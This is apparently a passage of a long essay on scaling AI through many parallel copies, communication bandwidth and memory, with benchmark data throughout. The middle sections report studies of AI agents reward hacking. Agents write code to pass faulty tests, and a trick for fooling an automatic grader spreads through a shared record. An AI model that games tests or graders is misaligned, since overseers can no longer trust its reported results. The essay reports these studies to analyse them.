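| BrowseComp-Plus, web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| WorkBench, office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
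| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| PlanCraft, crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

Across all the benchmarks and designs, the average change was −0.3%. The financial tasks gained most because they divided naturally. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third studied a firm's operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item in three turns. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting required any work. The messages between them took up reasoning rounds that a single agent could have used for the task.

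Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule is rough even in their own results. On the office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63% of the time, the best teams did slightly better, while on the command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34% of the time, most team designs did worse or barely better. The software and command-line results also come from only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences in them mean little. The teams of isolated agents don't show what repeated attempts can achieve, because the aggregator joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.

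Kim and colleagues kept the total budget equal, so they tested whether it is better to divide a fixed amount of thinking among several agents. A developer with spare chips can instead add agents and let each think as long as before. Moonshot's experiment is closer to that case. Its swarm can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls, according to the company's announcement, quoted by thezvi.

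Moonshot trained only the coordinator, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Early in training, Moonshot added a small reward for creating sub-agents, because the coordinator otherwise tended to do everything itself. It added another reward for tasks the sub-agents finished, because the coordinator could otherwise earn the first by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do.

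On WideSearch, a test of gathering information from many sources, the swarm scored 79.0% against 72.7% for a single agent, and it reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster. On a set of large jobs that Moonshot designed to suit parallel work, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%. The score rose most on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, from 60.6% to 78.4%. But a single agent scored 74.9% on that test when it discarded old material each time its context window filled up, so most of the swarm's gain there may have come from keeping each agent's context window clear. Lin suspects the same of Cursor's swarm.

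SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, got a less favourable result in February 2026. gu-log's *Kimi K2.5 Trains an Agent Commander with RL* (2026) reports that the firm ran 30 WideSearch tasks twice each, with a 30-minute limit per run. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.8% at a total cost of $93, while a Claude agent team scored 53.8% and cost $131. The two finished 46 and 47 of their 60 runs. The team's workers used a weaker model than the single agent, and some of these tasks can take more than three hours, so the test does not isolate the effect of teamwork. It does show that a team can do worse even on a kind of task that divides well and on which Moonshot's swarm gained.

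Kim and colleagues also estimate that their teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. Teams of isolated agents used the fewest, and teams that combined a coordinator with direct conversation used the most. Moonshot has not disclosed how much processing and memory its sub-agents use, as *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* points out, so nobody outside the company can say how much its speedup requires.

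The cost depends on which models do the work. In Cursor's new swarm, workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. The job cost $10,565 when GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the coding, and $1,339 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model wrote the code. The quality was similar. A large fleet of copies may therefore be affordable if only a few need to be the best model available.

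The alternative to a team is to let one agent work for longer, which also has diminishing returns. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines cost data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes it half the time. As an agent uses more tokens, its time horizon grows quickly at first and then levels off. For xAI's Grok 4, the cost per hour of human work was $0.40 at the most economical point and $13 where the plateau began. Beyond such a plateau, a second agent may be a better use of the money even if it adds much less than the first. Genewein and colleagues cite later work by Ord among studies of the trade-off between elapsed time and total tokens used when agents are added.

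### Shared goals and shared mistakes

Copies of an AI can all have the same goal and can exchange information much faster than people can. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. Human organisations have these layers partly because one person can listen to only a few others.

Cursor's experience supports only part of this argument. Its agents shared a goal, which prevents office politics, but they still duplicated and overwrote one another's work because they did not know what the others had decided. Better organisation then removed most of the conflicts without any change to the model. Developers can rerun a project with the same agents and a new structure, which human firms can rarely do with their staff. Developers may therefore learn to organise AI teams much faster than firms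 learn to organise people.

Similar thinking is harder to fix by reorganising the team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault. They cheated if they wrote code specifically to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

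In the main experiments, which used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. If 16 agents each cheated independently at that rate, a team would have about one cheater on average, and half the team would cheat in only a few teams per million. But among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated too. When the record contained only honest work, 4% cheated.

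Catching the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw the cheats in the record went on to cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the others. After three more rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents issued warnings, compared with 30% in networks without warnings.

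In repeated sampling, isolated copies fail together because they have the same weaknesses. These results show that copies that share their work can also fail together by picking up one another's mistakes. Isolation would prevent this but would also prevent the copies from dividing a job. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they do not show how often such a cascade would start in ordinary use.

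Similarity can be an advantage when the shared habit is good. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. A developer that trains one model to behave well gets the same behaviour from a thousand copies, which no employer can expect of a thousand people. But any flaw the developer misses will also appear in every copy.

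Agents in the same swarm do not always behave alike. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems and shared a library of results. One agent's trick for fooling the automatic grader spread through the library, and the swarm used it to get the last 34 problems past the grader in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the rest.

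Developers can try to make errors less alike by giving reviewers different information or by using different models to review. Lin reports that no single kind of review caught everything but that several kinds together caught more, and that reviewing was much cheaper than the original work. Review is more promising than a vote among the same models, because a reviewer only needs to find a fault and doesn't have to fix it. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much a group of identical models can gain from working together, beyond doing more work in parallel.

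### The parallel penalty

Models of AI progress usually represent all these losses with one number, the parallel penalty λ. If *R* is the amount of research effort happening at once, the rate of progress is proportional to *R*<sup>λ</sup>, with λ at most 1. Doubling the number of equally good researchers then multiplies the rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>. The table shows how much faster research would go with more copies.

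| Increase in copies | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 10 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 126 | 32 |

The exponent comes from growth economics, where Charles Jones used it in 1995 to allow for researchers duplicating one another's work. Modellers often choose values between 0.5 and 1, but these are largely judgements, because economists can rarely estimate λ on its own from historical data. Suppose technology *A* improves at a yearly rate proportional to *R*<sup>λ</sup>/*A*<sup>β</sup>, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. For progress to stay steady, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. If effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%, then β must be twice λ. A λ of 1 with a β of 2 therefore fits that history as well as a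 λ of 0.5 with a β of 1.

Even a reliable value of λ for human research might not apply to AI copies. It could be lower for them because they make similar errors, or higher because they communicate faster. Cursor's two swarms suggest that λ also depends on how the copies are organised, since the same model wasted far more effort on the same task under the old arrangement.

A constant λ may also overstate the gains from very large numbers of copies. Under the power law, every doubling of copies speeds up research by the same factor, however many are already at work. Under the formula for effective votes, by contrast, even a million voters with a correlation of 0.3 are worth no more than 3.33 independent ones. Copies doing research can add much more than that by working on separate questions, but if they increasingly repeat the same ideas, the gain from each doubling will shrink. The economist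 Philip Trammell has considered a firm ceiling on what parallel research can achieve.

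## Bandwidth in, out and between copies

Copies sometimes repeat one another's work because they have no good way to share what each has found. Bandwidth limits how much they can share, as well as how much a single system can take in from the world and do in it. Machines can have far wider channels than people, but a wider channel helps only if there is something worth sending and the receiver can use it.

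### Taking information in

People take in far more information than they use. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human senses gather about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour uses about ten. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The sensory figure comes mostly from the eye. A single cone, the type of cell that detects colour, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit 1.6 billion. The retina then compresses the signal, so the optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits a second.

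To measure behaviour, Zheng and Meister count only the differences that matter to the task, so they ignore how hard a typist hits each key. A fast typist hits ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. They measure perception the same way. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second.

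| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

These rates differ by a factor of ten, so "ten bits a second" is only a rough figure, but even 50 is far less than a billion. Which processes are counted matters more than this variation. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist there, called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates.

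Language models read much faster than people. Genewein and colleagues say that today's models can take in several books in seconds. If a model reads two 100,000-word books in five seconds, it takes in about 200,000 bits a second, assuming five characters a word and one bit a character. A person reading at the rates in the table needs three to five hours for one such book. Models read faster than they write because they can process all the words of a prompt at the same time, but must produce a reply one token at a time.

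Models must also convert images and video into tokens, which loses much of the detail. Google's Gemini 1.5, released in 2024, normally took one frame from each second of video and turned it into 258 tokens. An hour of video came to about 930,000 tokens, as many as several long books. A model that reads several books in seconds could process the video almost as quickly, but it would miss anything that happened between the sampled frames.

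### Acting through interfaces built for people

By the same count, models also write faster than people type or speak. GPT-5.6 Sol's top speed of about 300 words a second comes to 1,500 bits a second, compared with 10 for the typist. A model can do more with each bit by writing code. An agent renaming 10,000 files through menus, at three clicks per file and one click a second, would need more than eight hours. It could do the job in moments with a one-line command.

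Many interfaces allow only slow input by pointing and clicking, because their designers expected a person with a mouse. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured about 5 to 6 bits a second for people using a mouse. An agent may move the pointer faster, but it still has to wait for each page to load before choosing its next click. Developers can remove this limit by giving the agent direct access to the program behind the page.

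Some limits on machine speed protect the people who share an environment with machines. Zheng and Meister point out that programs may play the strategy game StarCraft against people only if organisers slow the programs' actions to a human pace. They also note that engineers designed roads and junctions for drivers who process about ten bits a second. Engineers could rebuild the roads for faster machines once people no longer drive, but until then a self-driving car must move at a speed that the people around it can handle.

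People also limit the pace when they have to check the work. At the reading rates in the table, it would take 33 to 54 people to keep up with a single stream from Sol, even if they never stopped to think. Genewein and colleagues expect this to become a serious problem for evaluating superhuman systems, because human reviewers cannot give feedback as fast as training would need it.

Physical limits slow robots down even when they can receive commands quickly. A robot arm with seven joints might accept a thousand 16-bit commands a second for each joint, or 112,000 bits a second, and still take two seconds to pick up a cup. Most of those bits keep the movement smooth. More bandwidth can let a system control more arms at once, but it can't make a chemical reaction finish sooner.

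### Text and internal states

Copies of a language model usually communicate in text. If the vocabulary contains 131,072 tokens, or 2<sup>17</sup>, each token carries at most 17 bits. Inside the model, each layer passes on a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A hidden state of 8,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 128,000 bits, about 7,500 times as many as the token.

This difference has led researchers to try passing internal states directly between models. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of these methods, argues that text loses useful detail. A hidden state can reflect the alternatives to the chosen token and their probabilities, while the text records only the chosen token. The sender also has to write a message token by token, and the receiver has to process it again. At 54 tokens a second, a 1,000-token message takes over 18 seconds to write.

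But the raw figures greatly exaggerate how much information a hidden state contains. Many of its numbers vary together, and small changes in others have no effect on what the model does. The state also depends entirely on the model's weights and its input. A passage of 100 tokens contains at most 1,700 bits, and no calculation on it can produce more information about the world. Another copy that reads the same passage can calculate the same state.

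Direct exchange can therefore help mainly by saving the time spent writing and rereading, and by giving the receiver details that the sender has read but would have left out of a written summary. Neither benefit comes close to a 7,500-fold increase in useful information.

### What experiments on direct exchange found

Several recent systems pass on a model's key-value cache, the numbers it stores for each token at every layer so that it doesn't have to process earlier text again. One of them, LatentMAS, reported an average gain of 2.8% over communication in text across nine benchmarks. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested whether such gains come from the content of the cache.

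They first gave the sender four made-up facts, each linking two strings of random letters. The receiver saw only a question about one of them, with four possible answers. In the main test, which used the model Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it was given the right cache. With a cache from a sender given irrelevant facts, it got 23% to 25% right, about chance. When it was given the cache from a different question, about 64% of its answers matched that question's facts, so it was clearly using the cache's contents.

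Cheng and colleagues then used ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, science and medicine, where the receiver was given the whole problem. They swapped the caches so that each receiver got one from a different problem. On the Qwen3 models, using the right cache instead of a swapped one changed scores by less than 2.8 percentage points, the gain that LatentMAS had reported. On the medical questions, replacing every number in the cache with zero lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using a cache from another problem lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver's performance apparently depended far more on having a normal-looking cache than on what the sender's cache contained about the problem.

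The two results are consistent, because direct exchange works when the sender knows something the receiver doesn't, and most benchmarks give every agent the same question. A team that has divided up a long set of documents would have more to gain. The experiment with made-up facts shows that a cache can carry information, but it doesn't show that a cache does so better than text, since those facts would fit in a few lines of text.

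How much information gets through also depends on the method of transfer. Cheng and colleagues found that a system called KVComm passed on only part of the information, and they detected no transfer of the specific facts with C2C, which translates one model's cache for a different model. Some information can be lost even between copies of one model. Mistral-Nemo-12B answered 84% to 86% of the questions correctly from the cache, but almost all of them when the facts were in its prompt.

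Caches are also large. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the cache takes up about 330 kilobytes per token, so a passage of 1,000 tokens needs about 330 megabytes, compared with about two kilobytes for the passage itself at 17 bits a token. A link carrying a billion bits a second would take 2.6 seconds to send that cache, and one carrying 400 billion, as in a modern data centre, would take about 7 milliseconds. Sending caches directly is therefore much more practical between neighbouring machines than across the internet.

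Researchers have begun to send only part of the cache. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a method that sends the cache from only one layer. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that sending selected parts of the cache largely preserved performance on tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding. This is further evidence that much of the raw capacity is wasted.

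Another advantage of text is that people can read it. Liu recommends internal states mainly for intermediate messages between closely linked agents with compatible models, and text wherever people need to inspect the exchange. Exchanging internal states is faster, but it makes it harder to notice when copies pass on mistakes or cheating, unless researchers develop good tools for reading those states.

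### Brain implants and the limits of the receiver

Bostrom argued similarly in *Superintelligence* that people do not need a brain implant to get information from the internet, because the retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. He added that extra data would do little to speed up thinking or learning unless the parts of the brain that make sense of it also improved.

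He also doubted that implants would let people exchange thoughts easily, because each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. Copies of one AI model share the same weights and so represent ideas in the same way, which makes direct exchange much more promising for them than for people.

Elon Musk, by contrast, has said that his company Neuralink aims to use implants to give people a high-bandwidth connection to AI, because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would still communicate at about ten bits a second, so he could just as well use a telephone. They think people overestimate how much they have to say, because being able to think of any one of many things feels like thinking of them all at once.

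Current devices are far too slow to test that prediction. The Brainfingers headband, which needs no surgery, achieved less than 0.5 bits a second in the comparison with a mouse. Zheng and Meister cite a speech implant that decoded up to 62 words a minute, about half the speed of a fast typist. Such an implant could transform life for someone who cannot speak, but it would not help other people communicate faster.

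*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) takes a more moderate position. More electrodes can make decoding more accurate, and word prediction can reduce the number of choices a user has to make. But a brain contains many half-formed words and actions that the person never chooses to express, and a device that read them all out would not communicate what the person meant. As decoding improves, the time people need to form and confirm a message becomes the main limit. Jiang also points out that the existing measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they can't rule out faster thought inside the brain. The ten-bit limit therefore describes human behaviour well, but is uncertain as a prediction about implants.

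### Lawrence's case for narrow channels

A narrow channel may also have advantages. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, compares how much a mind computes with how much it can communicate:

embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

He put a typical computer at about ten billion operations a second and a billion bits a second, which gives a factor of about 10. For a person, he roughly estimated 10<sup>18</sup> operations and 100 bits a second, which gives 10<sup>16</sup>. He compared a person to a racing car on bicycle wheels, with an enormous engine and very little grip on the road.

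Lawrence argues that this imbalance shaped human thought. People can share only a tiny part of what goes on in their heads, so they need good models of one another to convey much with a few words or gestures. In his example, a woman's mother is seriously ill. Her partner comes home, says nothing and starts making her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she realises that he knows her mother has died. The sound itself carries almost no information, but it means a great deal to her because the two know each other so well.

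Genewein and colleagues discuss a later version of the argument, in which the narrow channel also forces people to form abstractions, general ideas that summarise many details. A machine that can exchange all the details may never need such ideas and so may not learn to form them. They reply that training on human writing seems to teach models to understand human abstractions and reason with them. Lawrence has moved some way towards this view. In his lecture notes *The AI Moment*, he describes language models as "human-analogue machines" that picked up aspects of human culture by learning to reproduce it.

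An AI that can use human ideas may not be able to invent new ones. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. They call this possible limit the abstraction barrier, and suggest that AI systems may need to form ideas from raw data and test them against the world to get past it. AI models have already produced new mathematical results, but these don't settle whether models can invent new concepts, because a new proof can rely on old ones.

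A narrow channel can't be enough to produce abstract thought, since other animals have one too and do not develop scientific theories. Today's models may also have one. A model with 100 billion active weights performs about 200 billion operations to produce a token of at most 17 bits, or more than ten billion operations per bit. By Lawrence's measure, a text-only model is already much less like his computer of 2017. If he is right, passing internal states between copies would remove some of the pressure to summarise, but nobody has shown that this would make their ideas worse.

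### Between systems and inside them

Loosemore and Goertzel distinguish the bandwidth between AI systems from the bandwidth inside one. They expect communication between systems to matter little for AI research, because researchers can divide the work into many separate problems. In their view, a shortage would leave systems idle while they waited for a free channel.

That test would miss an important type of failure, in which a team suffers from poor communication while every member looks busy. When Cursor's agents lacked information about one another's decisions, they kept working and built the same component three times. Wider channels alone would not have prevented this, because the agents also needed to know which decisions to share.

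Loosemore and Goertzel take internal bandwidth more seriously. If every item in a system's working memory had to connect with every other, doubling the number of items would require about four times as many connections, and the system might run out of bandwidth before it could hold many more items. They still expect large gains from faster hardware before that point. Their concern applies in modified form to today's language models. In the standard design, each token can draw on every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons the model makes.

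## Long-term and working memory

A language model can keep information in three places. Training stores it in the model's weights, users and programs put it in the context window as text, and software can save it in an outside store, such as a folder of notes, for the model to search later. The context window serves as working memory, while the weights and outside stores serve as long-term memory. The three differ in how hard it is to add information and to find it again.

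### Weights, context and outside stores

A developer writes information into a model's weights by training it on text, which adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more likely. No fact has its own address. The model recalls what it has learned by processing its input, without a separate search. The main drawbacks are in training, which is expensive and can damage earlier learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the problem of damaged learning to research from 1989, which showed that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first. Developers can limit the damage by mixing in old examples, or by leaving the main weights alone and training a small extra set.

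The weights also hold far less information than the training text. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which would fill about 32 terabytes at 17 bits each. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so it can hold at most a small part of that text word for word.

Adding text to the context requires no training. As the model reads a token, each layer calculates lists of numbers called keys and values and stores them in the key-value cache. To produce a new token, the model compares another list, the query, with the keys of all the earlier tokens at each layer and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The model can therefore use the exact wording of a document it has just read, but it loses access to it once the software clears the context.

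The size of the cache follows from the model's design. This version of Llama 3 has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values). Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token therefore needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 megabytes, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. For a million tokens, a model of this design would need about 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as its weights. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate cache for their own text.

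A long context also slows the model, because the chips must read the cache as well as the weights for every new token. If they read 8 terabytes a second in total, the weights take 17.5 milliseconds and a million-token cache takes another 41. Generation would slow from 57 tokens a second with a nearly empty context to 17 with a full one. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that on leading open models, later tokens can cost up to seven times as much to generate as earlier ones. Users often don't notice, because providers quote a fixed price per token.

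Outside stores take up far less space because they keep only the text, about 2 megabytes for a million tokens. They can hold facts, records of past events, and skills, the three kinds of long-term memory that *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) distinguishes. Software can find a passage by matching keywords or by searching for meaning. To search for meaning, it turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The model still has to read these passages in its context before it can use them.

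*Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan et al., 2026) found that different designs shift work between writing to memory and reading from it. Saving a raw transcript takes almost no work but leaves the agent more to search and read. Having another model extract the important facts first adds work at the writing stage and leaves out anything that model doesn't select.

### How well models use a long context

The size of a context window shows how much text a model can accept, but not how well it can use that text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested three abilities separately in 30 models, on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall means finding a fact stated in the text. State tracking means working out the result of many changes, such as where a ball is after a long series of cup swaps. Pattern learning means making predictions from many examples, such as predicting a chess player's next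 move from a record of past games.

At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models had nearly perfect recall. On three of the state-tracking tasks, they often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing. Performance on tracking and pattern learning fell by as much as 80% as the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

A lack of space can't explain these failures. The position of a ball takes no more space to record after a thousand swaps than after ten, and a longer record of games should make a player easier to predict. But many models wrote out every swap until they reached their output limit. Others settled on a false pattern. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, concluded from two examples that the answer was always the last number in the data. Raising the thinking limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but a further increase did not. Yen and colleagues told the models not to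 use code, and an agent that could write a short program to track the cups would do much better.

Other tests suggest that the difficulty of the task can matter more than the length of the text. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested how well models reason about networks of connections described in long texts. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a difference small enough to be chance. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), with texts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens, leading models did well on many of the basic tasks, but their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that leading models have largely mastered RULER, which consists mostly of recall, but not Oolong, a 2025 test that requires combining information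 from across a text.

How much a model uses information also depends on where the information appears in the text. The three models in *General Decision Models* (2026) used evidence near the middle least, even in texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

Training a model to accept longer texts can also make it worse at other work. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-context and short-context versions of two families of open models, Phi-3 and OLMo 3. The long-context version scored significantly lower in 20 of 23 comparisons.

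Compaction, in which software regularly replaces old text with a summary, is an alternative to a longer context window. *You don't need long context* found that frequent compaction reduced leading models' accuracy little or not at all across a wide range of long tasks. Performance on long software projects did not collapse even when an agent could take only one action before starting a fresh context. A summary can therefore replace much of a large working memory if it keeps the details needed later.

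### Learning after deployment

Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed after release, but an agent can still learn by keeping transcripts, notes and code from earlier tasks. Qin, Deng and colleagues tested how much this helps with research in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). They gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while the other started afresh each time.

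A quarter of the way through the time allowed, the agents with memory led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

| Agent's model | Gain averaged over the whole time | Gain in the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

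Memory mainly gave the agents a faster or better start. With memory, Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. When Qin and colleagues removed the effects of an earlier and better first solution, none of the five agents still had an advantage from memory. Memory could also narrow the search. Very specific notes from earlier problems led Sonnet to stay with a weaker type of model. The benefit tended to grow over the sequence of artificial problems, so it might be larger over months of work.

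Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared different ways of remembering. They measured the share of the possible improvement that each system achieved:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%, because memory added 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The tasks came from six fields, including software, sales and disease forecasting. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full transcript in its context, had a gain of 25.4%. The table compares five methods that all used GPT-5.4.

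| Memory method | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0: extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full transcript in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex: compacts the transcript automatically | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE: updates a playbook after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full transcript works better than dedicated memory systems. On gain, however, it only tied with Mem0, and the margins of error for both were wide. The tasks also had only tens of problems each, which favours the full transcript, whereas no context window could hold everything from years of work.

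A database task shows how memory can mislead an agent. The agent answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables got new names and formats halfway through. Leading systems often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on 120 longer professional jobs, each with five assignments that build on earlier ones. In one job, an agent lists the bug fixes that a chip design needs, and must later adapt one of them and test it on an older chip. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all assignments when it could revise each once, and completed 23.3% of the jobs.

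Those figures understate how well Opus 5 did on the assignments it reached, because one failure ends a job and every remaining assignment counts as failed. It passed 86% of the first assignments, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second to fifth assignments that it reached. The pass rate didn't decline steadily, although the jobs in which it reached later assignments may have been easier. The test had no comparison group without memory, so it can't show how much memory contributed.

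Agents also fail to use information they already have. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a months-long coding project in which the agent proposed, three sessions in a row, building a component that already existed. The design documents were in its context each time. In a pilot for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents failed to act on a correct fact in their context about half the time.

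The best models tested by November 2026 could usually find a fact in a long text, but they still lost track of long series of changes. Remembering earlier research problems did little to improve their final solutions. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models may do better.

### Expertise as stored patterns

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2016) reviews research on human experts that gives a reason to expect more from memory than these results show. On this view, skill rests on mental representations, which are stored patterns that experts use to recognise what matters in a situation, what to expect and what to do. An experienced firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows how to respond, while a novice has to reason through the options. Long-term memory can therefore replace some of the steps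 needed to work out an answer.

In unfamiliar situations, experts combine patterns they have learned into a mental simulation of what might happen. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six stages, perhaps because their working memory is limited. Sotala argues that an AI with a larger working memory could run much more detailed simulations and correct them when they fail. In one of Klein's examples, a professor used three economic variables to predict how Poland would change as it adopted a market economy. He overestimated the rise in unemployment because he did not expect the government to be so reluctant to close unproductive plants. Adding that one factor might have improved the forecast considerably, so even a little more working memory could be valuable.

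But Sotala also warns that working memory is not the same as computer memory, so adding memory chips to a computer that simulated a brain would not let the simulated person keep more in mind. Differences in working memory between people may partly reflect how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information. The results of *LEAPS* fit this explanation, since the models had room for the whole text but often failed to keep track of what mattered.

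Learning reliable patterns from experience also requires feedback on which ones work. Weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right, and their skill is well established, but experience helps intelligence analysts much less because they often never find out. A machine that stored every case an analyst had handled would have the same difficulty if the records left out the outcomes. Sotala expects an AI to learn quickly from recorded outcomes, much as chess players improve by predicting each move in a grandmaster's game and then checking it.

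A larger store is also harder to search. If a search ranks one irrelevant note in 10,000 above the note an agent needs, about one wrong note ranks above the right one in a store of 10,000 notes, and about a hundred do in a store of a million. An agent that reads only the top ten results will probably miss the right note in the larger store.

Stored notes also go out of date. If each fact has a 2% chance of changing every month, 22% will be out of date after a year, and a task that depends on five of them has only a 30% chance that all five are still correct. An outdated note can do more harm than a missing one, because an agent may send a parcel to a customer's old address when, without the note, it would have asked for the current one. Checking each note prevents such mistakes but takes some of the time that memory was meant to save.

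### Pooling what copies learn

People have to learn most skills individually. In his earlier survey, Sotala suggested that a digital mind that had mastered a skill could pass it to all the others as a self-contained module. This would work only if skills can be separated from the rest of the mind, which is uncertain. The small extra sets of weights that developers train for particular tasks come closest today, but each works only with the model it was made for.

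Pooling is most useful for rare experiences. If an agent meets a problem once in a thousand days on average, at least one of a thousand copies will meet it on about 63% of days, and all of them could then learn from it. More copies do not help with lessons that take a long time to appear, such as whether a bridge design lasts ten years.

One way to pool experience is to merge the copies' records and train the next version of the model on them. Every copy of the new version can then use that experience without searching the records. But the records may show what a copy did without showing why, and Genewein and colleagues note that watching another agent's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. Suppose a copy enters the correct password because a user has just supplied it, but the record leaves out the user's message. A model trained on many such records may learn to make up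 a password when it hasn't been given one.

Copies can also share notes, which requires no training and works between different models. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), notes that agents built up from feedback remained useful to a different model. The limit is how much each copy can read. If a thousand copies each write a 500-token note every day, reading them all would add 500,000 tokens a day to each copy's context, or about 164 gigabytes of cache at the rate calculated above. Someone therefore has to select and combine the notes. A mistake in a shared note can also reach every copy, as the cheating did in Vaid's experiments.

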